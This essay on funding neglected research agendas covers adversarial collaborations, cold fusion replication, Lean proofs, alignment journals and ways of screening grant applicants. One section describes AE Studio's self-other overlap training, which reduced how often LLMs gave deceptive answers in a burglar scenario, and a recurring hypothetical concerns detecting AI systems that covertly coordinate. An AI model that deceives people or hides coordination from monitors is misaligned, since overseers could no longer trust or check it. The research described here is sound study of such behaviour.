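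IIT's supporters had more room to explain their failed prediction. They pointed out that only 12 electrodes covered the early visual areas where they had predicted synchrony, compared with 472 at the front of the brain. They also objected that the analysts had relaxed an agreed rule for choosing electrodes, but Ferrante and colleagues found similar results with a stricter rule. Finally, they suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted. Because the prediction had named a frequency range, this is clearly a revision. The shortage of electrodes is a better excuse, and the two sides could have ruled it out by agreeing beforehand how many electrodes a fair test needed.

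The design also called for keeping each theory's supporters out of data collection and analysis, but the separation was not complete. The consortium's website, ARC-COGITATE, lists Melanie Boly as both a proponent of IIT and the head of one of the sites that recorded from electrodes, though other people there collected the data.

### The fight over pseudoscience

The team presented its results at a conference in June 2023, and the press coverage described IIT as a leading theory. In September, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. Hakwan Lau, who helped write the letter, told Scientific American that the theory's scientific merit did not match the attention it received. Some signatories also thought its core assumptions were untestable. Critics objected that the theory implies even plants might be slightly conscious.

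Lau attended the workshop that led to the study, reviewed the paper for *Nature*, and has developed a rival theory. In his review, he complained that the team hadn't specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test each prediction. Liad Mudrik, one of the study's leaders, answered the charge that IIT was untestable by pointing out that the team had falsified one of the theory's predictions. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel worried that the pseudoscience label would push researchers towards small, safe hypotheses.

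In Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025), Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who does not support IIT, explains that he rejected the label but also found fault with the theory's defence. He concedes the critics' most important point, that the experiment did not test the core claim of either theory. It tested ideas about where in the brain each theory's mechanism would be found. In Lakatos's terms, each side could give up a protective assumption and keep its core claim.

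Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, add that several theories share some of the predictions, so a failure counts against all of them. If five theories each give a 90% chance that the front of the brain will respond, neither result would favor one of the five over the others. Before paying for a test, a funder should therefore ask which rival theory predicts the opposite result.

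### What the foundation got for its money

Seven years after planning began, the study had not eliminated any theories from the list. Lau told Zimmer he didn't get the impression that the challenges had affected the two theories. The money would have been poorly spent if the foundation had wanted a winner, but Dawid Potgieter, who designed the programme, had told Quanta Magazine in 2019 that he did not expect it to produce a single theory that explained everything about consciousness.

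The foundation did get a list of brain areas where each theory's supporters now expect particular activity. Mudrik says in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *COGITATE* (2025) that forcing theorists to be this specific was progress even before anyone collected data. The data are also free for anyone to reanalyse. The foundation also knows which disagreement to test next. IIT's supporters say denser recordings in animals could show whether the missing electrodes explain their failed prediction. The foundation is already paying for a related study in monkeys and mice, and Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) have published its protocol.

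The late psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who advised the project, thought adversarial collaborations could be worthwhile even if neither opponent changed their mind, because onlookers might change theirs. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it yet. The foundation is paying for a separate study that will interview researchers outside the collaborations to find out.

The physicist's agenda has no rival theories to test, but a game theorist might think her whole approach is hopeless because systems that coordinate can always hide it in ordinary-looking behaviour. The two could record that she expects her method to classify at least 70 of the 100 pairs correctly and that the game theorist expects no more than 55, and agree that a score in between would be inconclusive. They should also agree in advance how well the engineer must have trained the pairs for the test to count.

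A funder can start by paying for a joint review, which is cheaper. Corcoran, Haun and colleagues (2025) wrote one on the theories they were testing in another of the foundation's collaborations. The authors who define "tacit agreement" differently could write one too, listing cases that one definition counts as agreement and another does not. Two months of one author's time at the physicist's rate would cost $20,000.

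Funders can also pay for Registered Reports, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the results. This removes much of the reason to hunt for a positive finding. According to the Center for Open Science, the same foundation put up $1.125 million for consciousness researchers who publish this way.

### Outsiders who repeat the work

Sometimes a field's supporters report an effect that nobody else can find. In 1989 two chemists at the University of Utah, Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann, announced they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. Other laboratories could not reliably repeat the result, and most physicists abandoned the subject. A small group of believers kept reporting excess heat. Sceptics blamed poor measurement, and believers said the sceptics hadn't prepared their materials properly.

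Google funded scientists from neither group. According to *Google Funds Cold Fusion Research*, it spent about $10 million on researchers from MIT, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the University of British Columbia, the University of Maryland and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. They worked for several years on protocols and measurement techniques, and their own colleagues reviewed the results strictly before publication. Google kept the project quiet until 2019, which probably let them join with less risk to their reputations. Secrecy can also make it easier to hide a failure, so a funder who keeps a project quiet should commit in advance to publishing the results.

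The teams packed palladium with hydrogen or deuterium (a heavier form of hydrogen), heated metal powders in hydrogen, and struck palladium with a deuterium plasma. Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues (2019) reported in *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* that none of these experiments had produced evidence of cold fusion.

A null result should change a funder's mind more if the test was likely to detect a real effect. Suppose the funder starts with a 10% chance that the effect is real, and the test never gives a false alarm. If the test would detect a real effect 90% of the time, a null result lowers the chance to about 1%. If it would detect one only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to about 7%. Skilled outsiders with good equipment are more likely to detect a real effect. They also have no stake in the result, which makes it harder for believers to blame a null result on hostility,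 or for sceptics to blame a positive one on wishful thinking.

The null result is much weaker evidence against one version of the claim. Experiments in the 1990s had reported excess heat only when palladium held more than a certain amount of hydrogen. Curtis Berlinguette, who led the Google-funded work, told Discover Magazine that palladium holding that much hydrogen is hard to keep stable long enough for reliable measurements. In at least one case, the teams never reached the required starting conditions, so they could not rule that version out. The physicist Frank Close replied that being unable to rule something out is not a good reason to pursue it. That is a sound objection to spending another $10 million on the same question, but the teams had other reasons to continue.

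By then they had produced nine peer-reviewed papers and three preprints. Their work included better ways to load palladium with hydrogen, which could help with batteries and fuel cells. In 2025 Berlinguette's group reported in *Nature* that they had fired deuterium at a palladium target, and that using an electrochemical cell to pack more deuterium into the target made fusion reactions about 15% more frequent. The apparatus used far more energy than it produced, and it relied on fast-moving particles, so the result is not evidence for the 1989 claim. In *Has the case for fusion gone cold?*, Ball considers the team vindicated because it had argued that hydrogen in palladium was worth studying whether or not cold fusion was real.

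Research on a doubtful claim more easily produces useful by-products when the claim is closely related to respectable science. A funder should ask what outsiders would learn if the main claim were false. In the physicist's case, if a machine-learning laboratory tested her method and found that it failed, the laboratory would still have a set of AI systems with known patterns of coordination, which researchers studying other safeguards could use.

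### Turning a neglected idea into a measurement

AE Studio, which argues for funding many neglected approaches, has tried to turn one of them into an experiment. The approach draws on empathy research, which suggests that people use some of the same brain activity to represent themselves and others. AE Studio reasoned that an AI model must represent itself and the person it deceives differently, so training it to make those representations more alike might reduce deception.

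*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) describes the method. The researchers give a model two nearly identical prompts, one about itself and one about somebody else, and record the network's internal activity for each. They then adjust the network to reduce the difference between the two patterns. To test for deception, they give the model a scenario in which a would-be thief asks which room to go to, and the model has a reason to keep the thief away from an expensive object. An answer that sends the thief to the cheap object counts as deceptive.

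| Model | Deceptive answers before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 9.3% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 2.7% |

The researchers trained each model five times from different random starting points and tested every version on 250 examples, so luck can't explain drops this large. The 15 training runs took about 65 minutes in total. A sceptic could repeat the experiment in an afternoon, which would be much more useful than arguing about whether AI systems can have empathy.

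It is much less clear whether the results apply to deception in general. Two of the models deceived every time before training, which suggests that the prompt was close to an instruction to deceive. Many people would also prefer a model that misleads a burglar. And because the training makes a model treat prompts about other people like prompts about itself, the model could learn to send the burglar where it would go itself, without becoming more honest about anything else. A funder could test whether overlap between self and other causes the improvement by training one copy of the model on unrelated pairs of prompts and another on ordinary examples of honest answers. If either copy improved as much, the overlap would probably not be the cause.

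The choice of deception measure matters too. *Evaluating &amp; Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compared several measures with people's ratings of how deceptive a conversation was. The number of false statements had a correlation of 0.61 with the human ratings, while how far the listener's beliefs ended up from the truth had a correlation of 0.79. A model can mislead someone without saying anything false, and a test that only checks which room the model names would miss that.

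AE Studio's experiment is therefore good evidence that the method changes these models' answers, but weak evidence that it would make a more capable AI system honest. That is a reasonable outcome for a first grant. The next grant could pay people outside the company to write new scenarios, which the company would not see until training was over.

### What a proof checker guarantees

The physicist's agenda is partly mathematics, and a computer can now check much of that. Lean is a programming language in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program at its core checks that every step follows logically from the axioms and earlier results. If Lean accepts a proof, a reader can know that the theorem, as written, follows from the axioms without trusting the author or working through the argument.

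The reader still has to check the theorem's definitions and assumptions. Suppose the physicist wants to prove that her method finds every pair of coordinating systems, but mistakenly defines coordination so that no pair of systems could meet the definition. Her theorem is then true, because there are no coordinating pairs for the method to miss. Lean would accept it, although we learn nothing from it about any AI system. Someone also has to check the list of axioms a proof uses, which Lean can provide, because an author can add a convenient assumption as an extra axiom.

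AI can now produce proofs with very little human effort. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the papers came with Lean proof code, which a computer can check, leaving roughly 400 without it. Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that the company withdrew the three over a sign error, which a complete Lean proof of the right statement can't contain.

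A funder can now reasonably ask for a Lean proof of every important theorem. For the nine papers on the physicist's agenda, this requirement would have exposed the faulty main proof and forced each author to define "tacit agreement" exactly, so that anyone could see where the definitions differ. It would not have helped with the routine result, since Lean doesn't check whether a theorem is new.

When theorems are easy to prove, correct ones are also weaker evidence of ability. An applicant with a good AI model could produce twenty correct theorems about tacit agreement in a week without any of them being worth reading. Reviewers should therefore focus on the definitions and assumptions, which decide whether a theorem has anything to do with real AI systems.

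Suppose the physicist proves that coordinating systems always leave a statistical trace in their choices. Her proof assumes that each system picks the option with the highest expected payoff and that the observer knows the payoffs. Real neural networks do the first only roughly, and nobody can look up a network's payoffs. The funder could ask her to list each assumption, explain how to measure it in a real system, and show how the result changes if the assumption is slightly wrong. The engineer could then look for the trace in the 50 coordinating pairs. If only 20 pairs show it, the proof is still valid, but at least one of its assumptions is false for the other 30.

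### A journal for alignment

Someone has to decide whether a correct result is new and worth reading, and alignment researchers have mostly lacked a good venue for this kind of review. Editors and reviewers at general journals often don't know the subject. Machine-learning conferences rush their reviewers and favour short-term improvements in performance. Readers on online forums give a few popular posts close attention and most others very little.

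The Alignment Journal plans to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper, with bonuses for speed and quality, and expects to spend about $3,000 on reviewers for each paper. A reviewer also writes a public summary of each accepted paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. This would help grantmakers who can't follow the mathematics. With an ordinary journal, they learn only that the paper was accepted. In a trial at a 2025 conference, reviewing cost about $850 per paper, and the organisers saw very little conflict between authors and reviewers over the summaries.

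Reviewing all nine existing papers at $3,000 each would cost $27,000, less than a quarter of the physicist's grant. The journal estimates that a typical research paper in the United States costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so careful review would add 1.5% to 6%. A funder could start with an AI review service, which the journal says costs $30 to $50 per paper, and send whatever it finds to the specialists.

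The journal's scope suits some neglected agendas much better than others. According to the announcement of its editors and scope, it welcomes game theory, agent foundations and work on multi-agent systems. Vanessa Kosoy, who originated infra-Bayesianism with Alexander Appel, is a senior editor, and the game theorist Vince Conitzer is an adviser. The editors also want more negative results, including failed attempts to formalise an idea when the author can explain the failure. A proof that some kinds of coordination leave no trace would fit well.

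But a paper must make a claim that would still matter if its model or dataset disappeared. The editors plan to reject most benchmark papers without review, along with training methods that lack a theoretical basis and are judged mainly by performance. For now, they are also unlikely to consider cognitive science. They might reject AE Studio's experiment on both grounds, and the physicist's 100 test pairs would need an accompanying theorem.

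The journal is this strict partly to protect its own reputation. When discussing whether to include more philosophical work, managing editor Jess Riedel wrote that "even a slight perception of softness could hurt us in the beginning". That is understandable for a new journal, but the agendas with the weakest reputations may wait longest for good review as a result. When the journal announced its scope, it was still inviting selected papers and planned to open to everyone in October 2026. Until it has a record, a funder with an agenda outside its scope can copy the method by paying two specialists to review each paper and publishing their summary next to it.

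## Attracting capable researchers and screening applications

Checks can catch mistakes, but they can't make a weak researcher strong. A large increase in an agenda's yield therefore has to come mostly from changing who does the work. Funders can recruit researchers who would not otherwise have applied, and choose better among those who do apply.

### What it costs to move a scientist

Funders often worry that money earmarked for an unpopular topic will attract weak applicants. Able researchers already have work they prefer, so the applicants may be people who would work on any topic for a grant.

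*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studies how scientists respond to such money at the NIH. In most NIH competitions scientists propose their own topics, but the agency also issues targeted calls that reserve money for a topic it has chosen. Staff told Myers that they use these calls to fill gaps in what the NIH funds. The director of its mental health institute said one purpose was to "open up fields that have been relatively neglected", which is also the aim of the physicist's funder.

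Myers used software to compare the text of each call with scientists' earlier publications. Two documents score as similar if both use the same terms often, and rare terms count for more than common ones. Of the roughly 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call that Myers examined, only about one in 1,800 led to an application. In one version of the analysis, a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity raised the chance of applying by about 17 in 10,000, while the same increase in money raised it by about 4 in 10,000. Most of the response came from the scientists whose work was most similar to the call. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

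Getting a scientist to move by one standard deviation, a small change of topic, took about four times the expected funding. For a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys, a dengue vaccine trial in the same animals would be a close next project. A vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV would be about one standard deviation further away, and the scientist would need four times the money to be as willing to work on it as on the dengue trial. An abstract of an earlier version of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the cost at an extra $1 million a year.

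Some of the difficulty of changing research subjects is specific to biomedicine, where a single piece of equipment can cost over $100,000. A game theorist would not need to re-equip a laboratory. But Myers also lists specialised knowledge, personal taste and social pressure, and these would affect a game theorist too, perhaps more strongly if colleagues think the new subject is odd.

Because the estimate concerns expected funding, a funder may be able to attract researchers by improving their odds of winning a grant, without making the grant larger. An economist with a 10% chance of winning $120,000 can expect $12,000 from applying. If a direct invitation raises that chance to 40%, the expected funding rises to $48,000. This assumes that researchers respond to better odds as they do to larger grants, which seems likely for people deciding whether an application is worth a week of their time.

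### Did targeted money attract worse scientists?

Targeted calls at the NIH apparently didn't attract weaker researchers. Myers compared 4,949 applications to targeted calls with 29,488 to open competitions. Before applying, applicants in both groups had published about 17 papers on average as first or last author. Reviewers gave the targeted applications slightly worse scores, but in the years after the decision the targeted applicants published an average of 10.3 such papers, compared with 9.0 for the others. Myers concludes that more productive scientists may more than make up for the extra cost of targeted research.

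These figures compare people who answered different calls. They don't show that a scientist becomes more productive by changing direction, and most of those who answered targeted calls already worked in related areas. French evidence is less encouraging. *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023) reports an earlier study of a French agency, which found that research from its open calls drew more citations than research from its thematic ones, although the thematic winners gained more new co-authors.

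The fear that earmarked money will attract weak applicants is probably wrong when a large adjacent field exists and the call is close to what its members already do. It is more reasonable when no one does similar work, because capable researchers then stay away rather than give up too much to switch, and the people who apply are those with little to give up.

Researchers who are paid to move into a field may also not stay there. NIH winners at first published work close to the topic of the call, but drifted away again within a few years. In Sweden, Mancuso and Broström followed applicants to 21 targeted calls from 2011 to 2018. They found that applicants' research moved towards the topic of the call more than that of similar scientists who had not applied, but that winners moved no more than unsuccessful applicants.

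One explanation is that preparing an application gives people ideas and collaborators, which they keep even if they are rejected. Another is that people apply because they are already moving in that direction, which the matching could not fully rule out. Rejected applicants may also have found other funding, which is harder in AI alignment than in Swedish engineering or medicine. Still, a funder shouldn't assume that a grant changes what somebody works on, or that a rejected applicant has lost interest.

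### A call for people from other fields

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project tried to recruit researchers from other disciplines on a large scale. Its research agenda deliberately favoured areas "that we think the AI safety community currently underrates". *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) adds that progress would need researchers from many fields "who may have never considered this topic before".

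The call opened on 30 July 2025 and closed six weeks later. More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI assessed them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101, about one in eight. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to write a full proposal with help from a research sponsor. Expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60 of these, more than half.

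The winners include the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, whose project uses the economics of rules, incentives and information to study the control of AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford will test whether a training method that Silverstein helped to develop makes AI models more predictable. All four are applying tools they already use to a new problem. According to Myers's evidence, small shifts like these are by far the easiest to bring about with funding.

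The physicist's funder could do the same by rewriting the question in its call. That takes a few days, whereas moving the researcher could cost four times the grant. "How can we detect tacit agreement between AI systems?" will mean little to most economists, but some of them already study something close to "How can a regulator tell whether two pricing algorithms are colluding, if it can train its own examples?"

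The first stage is a weak point for unusual projects. The published timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the first decisions, so the most unusual of the 800 applications probably got only a quick reading. The sponsors helped only applicants who passed this stage.

It is too early to judge the research, and the funding has not been steady. The institute promised another round in the summer of 2026 when it announced the winners, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later stated that a similar programme was unlikely this year, although other academic grants would follow. That leaves about 740 unsuccessful applicants, some of whom have presumably spent weeks thinking about alignment for the first time. A small funder could ask the institute to forward them an invitation. Coefficient Giving found four projects worth funding this way among applicants the NIH had rejected, and the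 Swedish evidence suggests that some of the alignment applicants may already be working on the subject.

### An incubator without specialist mentors

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, tried to produce researchers with new agendas of their own. Adam Shimi, who designed its incubator, Refine, thought existing programmes relied too much on mentors with established agendas. Newcomers picked up their mentor's view of the problem while learning the subject, and then struggled to see the problem any other way.

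Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) describes the design of Refine. The program looked first for applicants who were "relentlessly resourceful", then for access to unusual ideas, and only then for an understanding of alignment. The LTFF paid for a stipend, travel and housing for five people for three months. They spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on the nature of the alignment problem. For the next ten weeks they proposed ideas, discussed them with Shimi, and either developed each idea or wrote it up and dropped it. Shimi was a generalist mentor who could find faults and promise in almost any approach without having one to promote.

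A few weeks after the programme ended, Shimi wrote in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* that it had scored zero out of five against its stated goal. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from existing ones. A third was still working out an idea, a fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted more training.

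Shimi blamed three parts of the design. Refine had advertised on websites and chat groups that people interested in AI safety already read, so it was never going to attract a linguist or a sociologist. Every participant lacked at least one trait needed to work independently straight away, such as tolerance for the strain or readiness to change their mind. And the programme should have started with an overview of existing research and exercises in finding flaws in it. Because it didn't, Shimi spent much of the mentoring translating participants' ideas into a form relevant to alignment.

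The score is harsher than the evidence warrants. If each participant had a 10% chance of founding a new agenda, which would be an excellent rate, a cohort of five would still produce none 59% of the time. At that rate, Refine would have needed 29 participants for a 95% chance of at least one success. Three months is also very little time to found an agenda. The participants published about 25 posts, and several alignment researchers thought the participants had come to understand the problem deeply, though some of the participants had worked on it before. All five said Refine had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done, but people who have just finished a paid programme with friends tend to speak well of it.

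Shimi ended Refine after one cohort because doing it properly would have taken more effort, MATS was already training many researchers, and Shimi thought Conjecture's own research was more neglected than field-building. Shimi had also come to distrust the goal, because training people to have new ideas leaves the next generation to answer the hard question of what alignment needs. The funder learned from Refine that selecting for unusual minds doesn't help much if the advertisement reaches only the usual audience. Nobody has tested the more interesting claim, that researchers do more original work under a generalist mentor than under a specialist.

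### A training programme with many small projects

AI Safety Camp is cheaper and takes more people. It puts newcomers into small teams, and each team spends about three months on a project its leader proposed. The organisers choose the projects, and the leaders mostly choose their teams. Supervision therefore depends on the leader, who may be almost as new to the field as the rest of the team. Conjecture thought the early camps lacked detailed feedback from generalist mentors, and that a later camp, which Shimi helped with, mostly trained people for established agendas.

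The consultancy Arb Research estimated in 2024 that 5% to 10% of the camp's participants became AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 each. At that cost, the physicist's $120,000 would pay for four to ten such researchers. But Arb relied partly on participants' own accounts of what they would have done without the camp. It also counted researchers without judging the quality of their research, and an agenda that already has six weak authors may not need four to ten beginners.

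The camp accepts some projects that a more conventional programme would turn down, and people disagree about whether it should. A short project by beginners is a cheap way to try a strange idea. But beginners are also the least able to tell when a strange idea is bad, and they may carry poor standards into their next job. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators were split over the camp in 2025, though the published figures don't include their reasons. A funder that likes only some of the projects could offer to pay for those and for a few days of an outside expert's time on each.

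| Route | Filter | Supervision | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | 60 of 800+ applications, in two stages | A sponsor for the full application, then access to an institute researcher | Established people from other fields, research not yet judged |
| Refine | Resourcefulness and unusual ideas | One generalist mentor | Five participants, no radically new agenda |
| AI Safety Camp | Organisers pick projects, leaders pick teams | The project leader | Perhaps 5–10% of participants become researchers because of it |

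The first route looks best for the physicist's agenda because the agenda needs one or two people who can already do game theory well, and neither of the other routes is likely to produce them within a year.

### When a good proposal costs almost nothing to write

A call for proposals that reaches more capable researchers also reaches more weak applicants, and AI has made it much easier for them to apply. Suppose a grant is worth $120,000 and a proposal takes 60 hours, which the applicant values at $60 an hour. Applying costs $3,600, so it's worthwhile only for people who think they have at least a 3% chance of winning. If a chatbot cuts the work to five hours, the cost falls to $300, and applying is worthwhile for anyone who thinks they have at least a 0.25% chance.

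AI also makes the written proposal a worse filter. In the earlier example, 160 of the 800 applications deserve funding. Suppose reviewers used to pass 80% of the deserving proposals and 20% of the rest, so that the shortlist held 128 of each. If AI improves the weak proposals so much that 60% of them pass, the deserving ones fall from half of the shortlist to a quarter. If the number of weak applications also doubles, the deserving ones fall to 14%, and the shortlist grows from the original 256 proposals to 896.

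Myers (2022), in *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests*, found that scientists who spent more time on fundraising did not spend significantly less time on research, which is consistent with the idea that writing proposals has scientific value of its own. If it does, applicants who let an AI model write their research plan may miss flaws they would have noticed by writing it themselves.

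In 2025, the NIH limited each principal investigator to six applications a year, after one person submitted more than 40 in a single round. It also announced that it would not consider applications substantially developed by AI to be the applicant's original ideas. Good Science Project's *A Top Scientist's Ideas as to NIH* also recommends caps, along with staggered deadlines. A cap stops a few people from each sending dozens of proposals, but it doesn't help when thousands of people each send one. Alignment funders are more likely to face the second problem, since most of their applicants want a single grant to live on.

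In 2025, the computer science section of the preprint archive arXiv stopped taking review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. This shifts the filtering to journals and conferences. The rule disadvantages neglected agendas, because their first useful publication is often a paper arguing that a question matters, and there may be no suitable journal to send it to. It also doesn't cover ordinary research papers, which AI can now write too, as OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts showed this October.

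Good Science Project proposes that the NIH keep changing its application format unpredictably, so that experienced applicants lose the advantage of knowing the formula. This might have worked when people wrote applications without chatbots, but a chatbot can adapt to a new form as soon as the funder publishes it.

### Signals that have lost their value

Polished prose, a thorough literature review and a proposal tailored to the funder used to show that an applicant had spent weeks on the subject, but now they show very little. Publication counts and routine theorems with correct proofs are also becoming less informative.

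This has some benefit, because these signals always favoured people who had learned the conventions. With an AI model, the physicist can find the economics literature on tacit collusion in an afternoon and rewrite her proposal in its terms. A capable applicant who writes English badly can get similar help. Funders who try to detect and reject AI-written text would mostly be punishing these people for a fault that no longer matters. It makes more sense to let everyone use AI for the proposal and give the proposal less weight.

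What remains useful is evidence that a weak applicant can't produce cheaply, even with a good model.

| Signal | What it can still show | Whom it can wrongly exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier work sample | What the applicant did before AI could do it for them | Young people, and those whose employer keeps their work secret |
| Interview about the applicant's own work | Whether they understand the choices they made | Slow thinkers, nervous people and those speaking a second language |
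| Small paid test | How they work on the actual question | People who can't leave a job, care for children full-time or lack permission to take paid work |
| Named supervisor | That somebody able has agreed to catch their mistakes | People without contacts, or whose question has no established experts |

Work samples from before about 2023 are the hardest to fake, but relying on them would shut out almost everyone now finishing a doctorate. For newer work, the funder can ask the applicant to explain it. Someone who wrote a proof can usually say which approaches failed first and what would break if one assumption changed, while someone who got it from a language model often can't. The interviewer has to know the subject well enough to recognise a bad answer, so a general grantmaker will need a game theorist's help for an hour.

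Interviews also favor confident applicants. Sending the main questions a day ahead would help people who think slowly, and the interviewer can hold back one or two follow-ups so that applicants can't prepare every answer with AI.

A supervisor's support for an application is weaker evidence of its quality if the supervisor gains from the grant. A professor whose department receives money for a student has a reason to agree to almost any project. The funder should ask what the supervisor will do each week, what they think is wrong with the proposal, and whether they would accept a result that no journal in their own field would publish. The funder shouldn't reject an applicant only because they can't find a supervisor. When few researchers work on an agenda, the funder may have to find one for them.

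### What a paid test is worth

A one-week test costs about $2,300 per applicant at the physicist's rate of pay. Suppose a quarter of the shortlisted applicants are capable, as in the example above, and that 80% of them pass the test, along with 20% of the others. Without the test, each competent project costs $480,000, because the funder also pays for three poor ones. With the test, 57% of those who pass are capable, and each competent project costs about $221,500, including all the tests.

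The saving depends on the test being hard to do with AI. If a model lets 60% of the weak applicants pass, a competent project costs about $401,500. Weak applicants can now use AI to pass many ordinary take-home exercises. Finding the error in the faulty proof would once have been an excellent test, but a good model might now do it in minutes.

A better test for this agenda would let applicants use any tool. Over a week, they might take two of the rival definitions of "tacit agreement", choose the one an experiment could use, and design the first ten pairs of AI systems. A game theorist would then spend half an hour with each applicant, changing the assumptions and asking what follows. The applicant's judgment would matter more than the quantity of text, and the funder would own ten usable designs even if it hired nobody.

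The four weeks that Alignment Project applicants spend with a sponsor could serve a similar purpose, because the sponsor sees how they respond to criticism. But 41 of the 101 shortlisted applicants did this work and received no grant. A small funder that asks for as much work should pay applicants for it, or the test will select for people who have a salary from elsewhere.

### Finding out whether the screen works

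A funder normally sees work only from the applicants it accepted, so it can't tell how many good ones its screen rejected. It can find out by giving the paid test to some applicants it rejected on paper. Testing 20 of them, chosen at random, would cost $46,000. If only one or two pass, the paper screen is probably rejecting few capable people. If eight pass, it is rejecting a lot of them, and the funder should look at what those eight have in common.

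Good Science Project's *Should We Limit the Number of Grants Per Researcher?* proposes a larger experiment of this kind for the NIH, which would randomly assign proposals to a track that favours newer investigators or to one that doesn't. Such an experiment is practical only for a funder with thousands of applications. A single alignment agenda will never have enough, but several funders could pool their results if they used the same test.

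None of this helps much if the right people never apply. So far the physicist is the only applicant for her agenda. The funder could pay her $2,300 to take the one-week test, and spend the same week writing to a dozen economists who study pricing algorithms. It should ask them a direct question in economists' terms, give them an honest estimate of their chances, and offer to pay for a few days' work before they commit to anything. Even if all twelve decline a grant, one might agree to supervise the physicist.

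## Learning from attempts to build new fields

If one of the twelve economists agrees to supervise the physicist and their results are good, the funder may want to pay for workshops, fellowships and professorships until the agenda becomes a field that can survive without its first funder. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), Luke Muehlhauser concluded that earlier funders had tried most of the obvious methods for building fields, and that these methods often work. But cryonics and molecular nanotechnology stayed very small for decades, and Muehlhauser suspected that their own supporters might have held them back.

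### Cryonics

Cryonics is the practice of storing people at very low temperatures once medicine can no longer keep them alive, in the hope that future doctors will revive them. Its adjacent field is cryobiology, the study of how cold affects living things. Robert Ettinger brought the idea of cryonics to the public in 1964 with his book *The Prospect of Immortality*. According to the historian McCray's *California Dreamin'*, cryonics became front-page news in January 1967, when a Californian group froze a former psychology professor. The group soon announced plans for a storage site, followed by a larger one for patients willing to pay up to $20,000. By 2017 only about 250 people had gone through the procedure.

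Some cryobiologists were friendly to cryonics at first. *Cold War* (Darwin, 1991) describes one who gave cryonicists practical advice by telephone during a freezing in 1968 and later became a fierce critic. Others accepted research money from cryonics supporters or sat on their scientific advisory council. Darwin says that by about 1970, colleagues had pressed every cryobiologist on the council to resign. A president of the Society for Cryobiology later threatened to boycott a company that made storage vessels, and for nearly a decade cryonics groups had no reliable commercial supplier.

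Darwin was a leading cryonicist and warns readers about his own prejudices. Muehlhauser's list of hostile acts also comes from a cryonicist's history, and he recommends Darwin's account above any other on the subject in his bibliography, so the two reports are nearly a single source. At least one of the acts is easy to confirm. The Society for Cryobiology's *Bylaws* (1995) let its governors expel or refuse to admit anyone who promoted "freezing deceased persons in anticipation of their reanimation". The rule lasted from 1982 to 2017.

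Darwin blames prejudice for cryobiologists' refusal to take this money. He points out that spinal-cord researchers gladly took money from paralysed patients who hoped for a cure that most doctors thought impossible. But the patients were only asking for research, while cryonics groups were also selling a procedure. A cryobiologist who thought the idea worth pursuing might still have feared that taking the money would look like accepting that the procedure worked.

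Cryobiologists could also be careless. In 1980 one of them urged California's regulators to act against cryonics, arguing in part that enzymes would destroy the body's cells very soon after death. Darwin cites a 1972 study of poisoned liver cells in which most of the structures that hold these enzymes were still intact after four hours. The cryobiologist could be wrong about the enzymes and still right that nobody will ever revive a frozen person. When an adjacent expert dismisses an agenda, a funder should check the expert's reasons separately from the conclusion.

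### Molecular nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal to build products with tiny machines that put molecules together in exact positions. Its founder, the engineer Eric Drexler, argued in a leading scientific journal in 1981 that designed proteins could form simple molecular machines, which could then build better ones. Five years later he published *Engines of Creation*, a popular book that also covered artificial intelligence, space travel and life extension. He and his wife, Christine Peterson, started the Foresight Institute to promote the technology, with donations from Silicon Valley entrepreneurs and programmers.

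Muehlhauser thinks that supporters of both fields sought publicity before doing much technical work and spoke dismissively of the neighbouring sciences. Chemists resented the attention, and some wrongly assumed it had brought in a lot of money. The chemists then kept the newcomers out, although the newcomers needed to recruit them.

The order of events is less clear-cut for nanotechnology than for cryonics, because Drexler published a scientific paper before his popular book, *Engines of Creation*. But his detailed engineering analysis came six years after the book, and he did no traditional laboratory work, which McCray says added to the controversy. Support from cryonicists didn't help his credibility either. They were among his first enthusiasts because the book described machines that might repair frozen tissue. In 1991 a Stanford engineering professor said Drexler was "too far out" to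 take seriously.

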